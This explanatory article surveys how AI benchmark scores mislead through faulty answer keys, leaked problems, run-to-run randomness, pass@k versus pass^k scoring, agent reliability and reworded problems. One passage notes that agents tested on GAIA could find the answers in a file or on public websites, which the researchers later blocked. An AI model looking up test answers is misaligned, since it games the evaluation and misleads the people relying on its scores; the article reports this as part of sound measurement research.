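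Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar, and it called the errors "small but critical". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored about 57% on the old Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 50% on that version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, so the old test may have had very little room left for higher scores, even though half of it looked unsolved.

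The errors may also have lowered o3's score of around 10%. If o3 would have done as well on the faulty problems, once repaired, as it did on the rest, its true accuracy was nearer 17%. The errors do not explain the gap between Epoch's result and the one OpenAI had announced, since a faulty key would have lowered both.

### Humanity's Last Exam, checked question by question

Humanity's Last Exam is harder to audit because its 2,500 questions cover many fields besides mathematics. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempted audit by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, some of them from the team that builds its Qwen models.

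The audit had two stages. In the first, outside specialists separately judged each question, its official answer and its reference solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and a question could be sent back for review if their answers differed markedly from the key. Internal reviewers made the final decision, and 668 questions passed unchanged. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable, models contributed more proposals, and a final panel chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. Repairs could not change what a question was meant to test. The other 689 questions remain in the collection, labeled "uncertain", with a note on the kind of expert who might settle them.

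One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked for the acceptance rate when the same model is used as both draft and target. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips introduce small numerical differences. In theory the two sets of probabilities are identical and the rate is exactly 1, so a model that reasoned correctly from the algorithm would have been marked wrong.

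Fewer than 1,143 keys were faulty, because many revisions changed only the reference solution, which is not used in scoring. Zhai and colleagues therefore report results separately for the questions whose wording or answer had changed. They ran each model five times and used only questions without images.

| Model | All questions: original | All questions: corrected | Changed questions: original | Changed questions: corrected |
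|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so roughly a quarter of the questions must have had a fault that could affect the score. As with FrontierMath, the models' overall ranking did not change.

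The gaps between models did change. Gemini 3 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 15.5 points on the original questions and by 11.8 on the corrected ones, so the errors had exaggerated its lead. Evenly spread errors should have narrowed it, as in the example of 90% and 60%. On the changed questions, the two models score nearly the same after correction, but before correction Gemini matched the official answer more than twice as often. It may have been better at guessing what a badly worded question meant. It may also have been trained on some of the questions and answers, since the exam had been public for months. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

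Faulty keys also distort calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Much of the apparent overconfidence had been high confidence in correct answers that the key marked wrong. For questions with faulty wording, every tested model's confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the wording was fixed, so unusually low confidence may help auditors find bad questions.

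These gains may be overstated. When reviewers recheck questions because a model disagreed with the answer key, they are more likely to find errors that lowered models' scores than errors the models share with the key. Such an audit will tend to raise scores more than a check of every question by experts who never saw a model's answer. Zhai and colleagues left the final judgment to experts and did not accept agreement among models as proof, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, was also among those tested, though it gained no more than its competitors.

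### Platinum benchmarks: are the last few failures real?

Auditing an easy test can reveal differences in reliability that wrong answer keys hide. Suppose a model scores 96% on 1,000 school-level problems, and 30 of its 40 apparent failures come from bad keys. Its real error rate is 1%, not 4%. A second model that makes no mistakes will score 97%, and most readers would take a one-point difference for noise. Developers tend to abandon a test as solved at this stage, although with a corrected key it could start to measure whether a model is dependable.

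In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined fifteen older benchmarks, including the school mathematics collection GSM8K. They ran a range of leading models on the benchmarks, inspected by hand every question that any model failed, and corrected or discarded those that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. They called the cleaned sets platinum benchmarks. A model that is reliable on simple tasks should score 100% on them.

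The leading models of early 2025 did not. Removing the bad questions eliminated many failures, but others were real, including some on elementary word problems. A few followed a pattern, such as when some models regularly named the first event after being asked which of two events in a passage happened second. A user could easily run into this sort of weakness, but an average of 96% doesn't reveal it. The method still misses any question on which every model gave the same wrong answer as the key, so the cleaned sets may contain a few errors that inflate the models' scores.

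### How researchers detect leaked problems

A test with a correct answer key can still be contaminated, meaning that its questions or answers were in the model's training data. A developer can check for this directly by searching the training data for long runs of words from the test, though a simple search misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they have to infer a leak from how the model behaves.

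One approach compares a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer could not have seen. This is possible with the old version of FrontierMath because Epoch withholds from OpenAI the solutions to 53 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, along with 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If OpenAI's models had learned from the solutions the company has, they should do better on those problems than on the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the GPT-5.2 Pro results.

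| Model and test | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out by Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4 both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, perhaps because those problems are easier. A leak would produce the opposite result, which is what happened on Tiers 1–3, but Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. With only 53 withheld solutions, the random error on the ten-point difference is about seven and a half points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage. It does rule out the possibility that OpenAI's models score well mainly because they have the answers.

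A completion test can detect leaked problems without using secret questions. The tester gives the model the opening of a published problem and asks it to continue. Many continuations would make sense, so a model that reproduces the original wording, numbers included, has almost certainly seen the text. But a model that fails to recite a problem may still have learned its answer.

### What the Qwen results did to claims about reinforcement learning

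Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, applied the completion test to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems that researchers often use to compare training methods. They showed each model the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, reproduced the remaining 40% exactly for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, did so for 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems, although the missing part often contained the question. On a set of problems compiled after its release, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text exactly.

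This mattered beyond one model because many academic papers on reinforcement learning used Qwen models, which were free to download, good at mathematics and cheap to train further. Some of those papers had reported very odd results. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Taken at face value, this would mean that most of the gain from reinforcement learning had nothing to do with learning what was correct.

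Shao and colleagues found that the effect largely failed to appear in models from other families. They proposed that Qwen already had a useful habit of working through problems in something like computer code, and that almost any further training made it do this more often. Wu and colleagues thought the training was drawing out memorized answers. To test this, they used a program to generate arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards improved its results steadily, while random and inverted rewards did not.

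That experiment supports memorization, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation, because a habit that helps with competition problems may be of little use in long arithmetic. Under either explanation, a gain measured only with Qwen models on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a training method works. The findings don't show that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards achieves nothing, since correct rewards worked on the clean problems and DeepSeek's R1 solved 75% of an AIME exam released after the model.

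### Tests built from new problems

R1's result on that later paper is an example of the most common remedy, testing a model on problems written after its training ended. Competitions make this fairly easy because every year they supply new problems that experts have written and checked, along with human results for comparison.

LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects programming problems from contest websites and records when each was published. A tester can then score a model only on problems newer than its training data, or plot its success by month of publication. A sudden drop around the date the training data ends suggests that the model had seen the older problems. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek coding model's scores dropped on LeetCode problems published from about September 2023, and GPT-4o's on those from about November. A drop could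 also mean that the contest had become harder, so it helps to check whether scores also drop in the same month for models with later training data.

For MathArena, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run models on each mathematics competition as soon as possible after its problems appear, with several attempts at every problem. To see whether older scores were inflated, they compared results on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One year's exam can be harder than another's, so they used human contestants' scores to estimate how much of a change to expect. Most models did better on AIME 2024 than this estimate predicted, which Balunović and colleagues took as a strong sign of contamination. But the best models also did well on the new contests, so although leaks had inflated scores, they were not the main source of them.

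Such contests have since become too easy to distinguish between the leading models, and testers have moved to research problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gave AI systems ten research problems and had experts grade the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved seven.

### What a new problem can share with old ones

A recently published contest problem may reuse an old idea. In February 2025, just after the first AIME 2025 exam was held, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched the web for its problems and found close matches for several of them on public sites. The same doubt applies to R1's 75%. Even without a close match, competition problems draw on a limited stock of techniques, and a model trained on thousands of past exams will have practiced most of them, as human contestants have. Success on a new exam is good evidence that a model can apply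 familiar methods to new numbers and in new combinations, but weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar types of problem.

New contests are also small. If a model solves 80% of a 30-problem contest, its score has a random error of about seven points from the choice of problems alone, and averaging many attempts at the same problems does not reduce it. A modest drop from one year to the next, such as R1's of under five points, could come from contamination, a harder contest or chance. Solutions also go online within days, where models with search tools can find them and later models can learn them in training.

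On research-level problems, remembering is hard to distinguish from reasoning. *FrontierMath Erdős* uses the mathematician Terence Tao's phrase "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". At one end of this range, the full solution is in print and the model repeats it. Towards the other end, the model combines known results in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI describes this analysis as preliminary. A search for leaked test questions would not have caught the shortcut, because the preprint was ordinary mathematical literature and the problem itself had not leaked.

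Open problems avoid most of these difficulties because they have no known answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of unsolved questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which models attempt without human help in a fixed, published harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it, although OpenAI reports a near-perfect result for the model on FrontierMath Tier 4. A forgotten paper may still turn out to contain a solution to one of the problems. Failures are also hard to interpret, since some of the questions may be beyond any current method.

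## Repeated runs of the same question

A test can mislead if the model attempts each problem only once, even when the answer key is correct and the model has not seen the problems before. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, with the same wording and settings. Testers can repeat the question to measure how often this happens, but the result depends heavily on whether they require one success among several attempts or success on every attempt.

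### Why the answers differ

Most of the variation comes from the random choice of each token. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. The random number generator behind these choices starts from a number called the seed, so a new seed produces different choices. In a long reasoning trace, one different token near the start can lead the model to a different method and answer thousands of tokens later.

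Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit of the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics chip splits long sums among many parallel units, and the split can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digit can determine which one the model picks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute the differences they saw at temperature zero to effects of this kind.

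Providers of reasoning models often don't let users set the temperature. Users who can set it usually choose a fairly high one. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), which describes a small reasoning model from Microsoft, gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the recommended range for such models, so that they explore different lines of reasoning.

### How chance produces false gains

Random variation on a small test can easily look like progress. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 complete runs of nine models on AIME 2024, MATH-500, and AMC 2023 (a set of 40 competition problems). Only the seed changed between runs, yet pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. On AIME, one or two lucky answers can change the ranking of models of similar strength.

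The top of that range is surprisingly high, because if a model's attempts at 30 questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about nine points. The largest figures may be the difference between the best and worst runs, or something may have affected whole runs at once. Even much smaller variation can produce misleading results. Suppose a research group tries ten changes to a training recipe, none of which has any effect, and tests each resulting model once on an exam with a standard deviation of six points. On average, the best of the ten will score about nine points above its true level, and a paper that reports only that score will seem to show a solid improvement.

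Averaging many runs reduces random error. If a single run has a random error of six points, averaging 64 runs, as DeepSeek did for R1, reduces it to 0.75 points, although the score still depends on the choice of problems. Averaging five runs leaves an error of 2.7 points, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* warns that two separate sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can give noticeably different results for the same model.

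Training also involves random choices, and averaging one model's answers doesn't show their effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, for models fine-tuned to reason in Greek, changing only the training seed moved accuracy more than any change to the data or the recipe did. Confirming the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 training runs per condition. An effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Few research groups can afford that many runs. Other results hardly varied. Across the three seeds compared, every reasoning trace was in Greek, and average trace length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

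Scores on some tests vary much less between runs. *DERELAB* (2026) uses program-generated questions to measure reasoning about general rules that have exceptions. Eight models took 20 separately generated easy versions of the test, and about 95% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between models and conditions. A generated test can be as long as the tester likes, and chance affects scores less on a longer test. The percentage also tends to be high when models differ widely in ability, so it is less reassuring when comparing two models of similar ability.

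### Two ways to score several attempts

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a question and c of them are correct. Two formulas describe what would happen if someone drew k of those attempts at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first formula gives the chance that at least one of the k attempts is correct, and the second gives the chance that all of them are. With k = 1, both reduce to c/n, which is pass@1. Increasing k can raise pass@k but never lower it, and has the opposite effect on pass^k.

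If a model answers a question correctly in six of eight attempts and k is four, there are 70 ways to choose four of the attempts. Every set of four includes at least one correct answer, because the model failed only twice, so pass@4 is 1.0. Only 15 of the sets contain four correct answers, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. A developer could truthfully report the same eight answers as 75% (the share correct), 100% (pass@4) or 21% (pass^4).

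Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overstates reliability on average, and here it gives 0.32 rather than 0.21. A model with a true success rate of 75% will sometimes get all eight attempts right, for which the formula gives 1.0, and sometimes only five, for which it gives 0.07. Over many sets of eight attempts, the formula's results average 0.32, the true value for that model, while the results of the simpler calculation average more.

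The two measures can distinguish between models with the same pass@1 score. For example, one model might always solve the same three-quarters of the questions and never solve the rest, while another has a 75% chance of solving each question.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same three-quarters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Solves each question three times in four | 0.75 | 0.996 | 0.32 |

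These models would suit different uses. Someone who learns which questions the first model fails can avoid giving it those and trust it with the rest. The second model could fail on any question, but it is very useful to someone who can check its answers and try again, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. Real models are somewhere between the two.

### From tau-bench to four out of four

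Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k tries at the same task, in 2024 with the customer-service test tau-bench. A company that automates refunds needs the same request to end the same way for every customer, so one success in several tries is of little use. The best agents of the time completed fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

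Some of the failures in tau-bench came from errors in the test itself. Rabanser and colleagues cite a later audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. An agent that handles such a task correctly every time is marked wrong every time, which makes it look incapable rather than inconsistent.

OpenAI used a version of the strict measure in December 2024 to promote a product. *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* announced a $200 monthly subscription that included o1 pro mode, a version of o1 that uses more computation on each answer. To show the mode's main advantage, OpenAI reported "4/4 reliability", which counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in all four attempts. For Codeforces contests, where entrants can submit several programs, it used the worst of four programs for each submission. *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its 'Most Intelligent Model'* (Johnivan,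 2025) gives the figures for the models that OpenAI compared in June 2025.

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, 4/4 | GPQA Diamond, one attempt | GPQA Diamond, 4/4 | Codeforces rating, one attempt | Codeforces rating, worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 93% | 90% | 84% | 76% | 2748 | 2301 |
| o3 | 90% | 80% | 81% | 67% | 2517 | 2011 |
| o1-pro | 86% | 80% | 79% | 74% | 1707 | 1423 |

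On a single attempt, o3 scores higher than the older o1-pro on every test. It leads by two points on GPQA Diamond and by four on AIME. When all four attempts must be right, o3 trails by seven points on GPQA Diamond, and its lead on AIME disappears.

On GPQA, o3's errors were concentrated in a minority of questions. If it had an 81% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get only 43% of them right in all four attempts, but it got 67%. On the remaining third, where it failed at least once, it was right in about 42% of its attempts.

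Extra computation would plausibly raise the strict score more than the ordinary one. Suppose a product internally samples five answers, each with a 75% chance of being right, and returns the most common. It will be right at least 90% of the time. It will be right four times in a row at least 65% of the time, compared with 32% without the vote. OpenAI has not said whether its pro models work this way. On AIME 2024, o3-pro's ten-point lead over o3 in 4/4 reliability amounts to three problems.

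### Easy questions that must be right every time

OpenAI's strict test used difficult questions, on which some failures are to be expected. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to questions that most people can answer in about a minute. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test, which Google released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants with different surface details, such as names or layout, and 79 of the families use images.

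Eighteen models answered every prompt six times without tools. From those answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated pass^4 for each prompt and then multiplied the four results within each family. The product, called family pass^4, is the chance that all 16 attempts succeed, four at each of four prompts. (A score called reliable@k applies a similar all-or-nothing rule to reworded instructions.)

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | family pass^4 |
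|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single attempt but average 85.8% on family pass^4. Nearly every model solves at least one prompt in every family at least once, so Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the ability.

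A model that solves one picture puzzle in a family cannot necessarily solve the other three. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts with mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra is very consistent, scoring 97.9% when it needs one success in four attempts and 97.5% when it needs four in four. It fails the same 2% or so of prompts nearly every time, and because those prompts are scattered over different families, it fails about 8% of the families. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much less consistent, with 31 points between the two scores.

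Kelly and colleagues point out that failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing others in the same family, which suggests that the models don't lack the skill as a whole. But different models often fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 in 324 on the other three prompts combined. This looks more like a variant that is harder for models than like a momentary lapse, even though human reviewers had judged that all four prompts had the same logic.

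Faulty prompts matter more under this kind of scoring, because one bad variant makes its whole family impossible to pass. Google's reviewers discarded 115 of 251 candidate families for ambiguity, wrong answers and similar problems. GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall is equivalent to about ten families, so even a few remaining errors would account for a noticeable part of it. Testing each prompt only a few times can also hide occasional failures. A model that fails a certain prompt once in a hundred tries will pass all six attempts 94% of the time, but a business that sends the prompt a thousand times a day will see about ten errors.

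### How reasoning affects consistency

More reasoning effort generally makes models more dependable on these easy questions. Going from low to high effort raises Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gains 32 points between its lowest and highest tested settings. The share of families in which the model solves something at least once stays near 100%, so reasoning seems to make occasional success more regular. Gemini 3.6 Flash rises from 8.0% with no reasoning tokens to 44.7% at high effort, and most of that gain appears at low effort.

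The benefit of higher effort depends heavily on the type of question. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following prompts, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on purely visual ones. A model that has misjudged which objects overlap can reason about them for a long time without correcting the mistake. Kelly and colleagues, using another language model as the judge, classify 73% of all wrong answers as errors of visual perception. A few models, such as Gemini 4 Neon, do as well at low effort as at high.

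### What it means that models had failed the prompts before

Humanity's First Exam kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. It then accepted a variant only if at least one of seven models did. The test therefore consists of questions that models are known to fail, so a score of 92% is not the success rate on ordinary easy questions, which is presumably a good deal higher. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this.

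The filter also lets in some prompts through bad luck. A prompt that each of five models fails 1% of the time has an 18% chance of producing at least one failure in 20 attempts and getting in. At a 10% failure rate, the chance is 88%. Prompts that models never fail cannot get in. The filter therefore favors prompts that produce a gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time, so the size of that gap is partly a result of the design. When the authors had to drop a surplus variant, they usually dropped the one that models passed most often, which lowers scores slightly further.

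To qualify for the test, a prompt needed failures from a panel of models. In the test's favor, 16 of the 18 evaluated models were not on these panels because they came out after the authors had finished collecting prompts. However, answers from evaluated models did influence the later quality audit and the choice of which variants to drop. Kelly and colleagues add that models do about equally well on originals and variants, but this is a weaker argument because the authors filtered both. The ranking also deserves some caution because the final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the prompts will tend to be harder for Google's and Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's models hold four of the top six places.

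People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people attempted each original prompt, and the final set includes only prompts that at least three of them solved. Even so, the average person got 90.8% right, less than the top models do on a single attempt, and all four people were right on 86 of the 136 prompts. They had to work without calculators or copying and pasting, and their most common mistakes were in the mathematical and language questions rather than the visual ones. No one has measured how often the same person would answer a question correctly in 16 out of 16 attempts.

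### Agents that take a different route each time

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, can vary between runs in its actions and costs as well as its result. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents on GAIA's 165 tasks, which involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and on the 26 tau-bench airline tasks without known errors. Their preprint covered 14 models, and the final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5.

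Each agent performed every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed such things as field names and date formats. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. From this they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether the agent reaches the same outcome, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money.
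- Robustness compares accuracy before and after tool failures, format changes and rewording.
- Predictability concerns how well the agent's confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as those on refunds, and how much harm results.

The overall score averages the first three groups. The researchers left safety out because a rare disaster would disappear in an average.

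Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy.

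One of the twelve measures contained a mathematical mistake in the preprint. Outcome consistency was supposed to run smoothly from 1, when all runs of a task end alike, to 0, when half succeed and half fail. If p is the share of successful runs, the preprint's formula was

1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

where s² is the sample variance, which divides by K − 1 for K runs. For results that are either pass or fail, s² equals p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). The fraction is therefore K/(K − 1) for every task with mixed results, and the formula gives −1/(K − 1), or −0.25 with five runs. The software then replaced negative values with zero. An agent that succeeded four times in five got the same score as one that succeeded three times in five, and the measure simply reported the share of tasks with unanimous results.

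After four readers independently noticed the problem, the researchers changed the formula to (2p − 1)². Four successes in five now score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the final version also blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including a file containing them and copies on public websites. An agent that looks up the answer each time will seem both accurate and consistent.

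The mistake made agents look less consistent than they were, but it hardly affects the main finding, because outcome consistency makes up only one-ninth of the overall score. With the new formula, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87 for outcome consistency. Even the top score of 0.87 implies mixed results over five runs on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks, and the lowest score implies mixed results on about 50% to 70%.

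Comparing reliability with accuracy is a more serious difficulty. In the Princeton results, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, well above several more accurate agents, because an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. When weak agents already score high, the scale leaves little room for improvement. Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy, since an agent with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96 however its failures are spread.

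In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why they might be wrong. Unpredictable failures may stop mattering if accuracy gets high enough, but they think unsupervised, high-stakes work would require accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They also note that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, would reach 100% in three years if it kept improving at the same rate. They expect progress to slow because each tenfold reduction in failures should be about as hard as the one before.

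Newer models seem more reliable on simpler tasks. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the single-attempt failure rate on Humanity's First Exam fell by about a third, from 3.2% to 2.2%, and the shortfall in family pass^4 fell by more than half. However, the test uses single questions. Small error rates compound in tasks with many steps, which is one reason success falls as tasks get longer.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or only consistency?

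Researchers also use repeated attempts to study how training changes a model. Before reinforcement learning, a base model may solve a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, while the trained model solves it most of the time. In that case, training may only have made the model more reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k with large values of k, the number of attempts at each problem. They compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, across several model families and training methods, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k was small. The base models overtook them when k was large, so the base models could sometimes solve problems that the trained ones no longer could. The range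 of solvable problems often shrank as training went on.

A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%. But with repeated attempts, the trained model can never exceed 80%, while the base model passes 80% at 32 attempts and approaches 100%. Training could have this effect because it makes successful approaches more likely and all others less likely, and because the model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt.

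Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base models and remain limited by them.

The main objection is that a model given many attempts at a short-answer question can get it right by luck. A program that guessed at random among AIME's thousand possible answers would have a 0.1% chance on each attempt, but after 1,024 attempts it would have guessed the right answer to about 64% of the problems. A base model's sensible guesses would do better. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and inspected some of the solutions by hand. Their programming results are harder to dismiss, because a lucky guess is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

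Wen and colleagues tried to exclude lucky answers with a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They used it to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On this measure, the trained model was ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Judging so many traces requires an automatic verifier, whose mistakes can add up over a thousand attempts just as lucky answers do. The verifier may also reject base-model attempts that contain a sound idea but explain it badly. Still, the result shows that at least part of the base models' advantage at large k depends on scoring answers alone.

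The dispute matters less than it seems to someone who needs one answer. A base model that is right once in 500 attempts is useful only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, can identify the correct attempt. Without such a check, the trained model's higher pass@1 is a real gain, even if the base model could already have found every solution in enough attempts. The dispute matters much more for predicting how much training can improve a model. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, its benefits should run out once the model reliably solves the problems it could previously solve only by luck.

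One way around such a limit is to bring in solutions from elsewhere. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families improved at both pass@1 and pass@256. The gain at 256 attempts suggests that the trained models could solve problems that the base models could not solve in practice. It does not show that the models would have discovered the new reasoning through trial and error, because the teacher supplied some of it.

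## Reworded, altered and incomplete problems

Repeated runs show how often a model solves a problem in one exact wording. To test whether its success depends on that wording, researchers alter the problem, keep the old answer or work out a new one, and compare the model's results on the two versions. They call such a change a perturbation. They also perturb formatting instructions and a model's own working, but most of these tests alter the problem itself.

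The comparison is most precise when each altered problem is paired with its original. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 originals and 82 of the altered versions, with ten problems going from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. The standard error of the eight-point drop is about 3.4 points. It would be about 4.9 points with two unrelated sets of 100 problems.

A drop in score can mean different things, depending on what the testers changed. An original problem might read, "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 26.

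| Change | Altered problem | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Surface details | A potter fires 12 batches of 8 cups and sells 70 cups. How many cups are left? | 26 |
| Irrelevant addition | A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 rolls. The bakery across the street sells 40. How many rolls does the baker have left? | 26 |
| New solution method | A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells as many full bags of 7 as possible. How many rolls are left? | 5 |
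| Missing information | A baker makes 12 trays of rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many rolls are left? | The problem does not say how many rolls are on a tray |

A model that had memorized "26" would pass the first two tests, so testers often change the numbers too. A model that had learned to multiply and subtract, but not when to do so, might answer 89 to the third problem and invent a tray size for the fourth.

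### New numbers and irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from the school-level collection GSM8K into templates with slots for names and numbers. Software filled each template 50 times and recalculated the answers, producing 50 versions of the 100-question test. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Google's small Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1%. The strongest models changed less: GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%, o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7%, and o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%.

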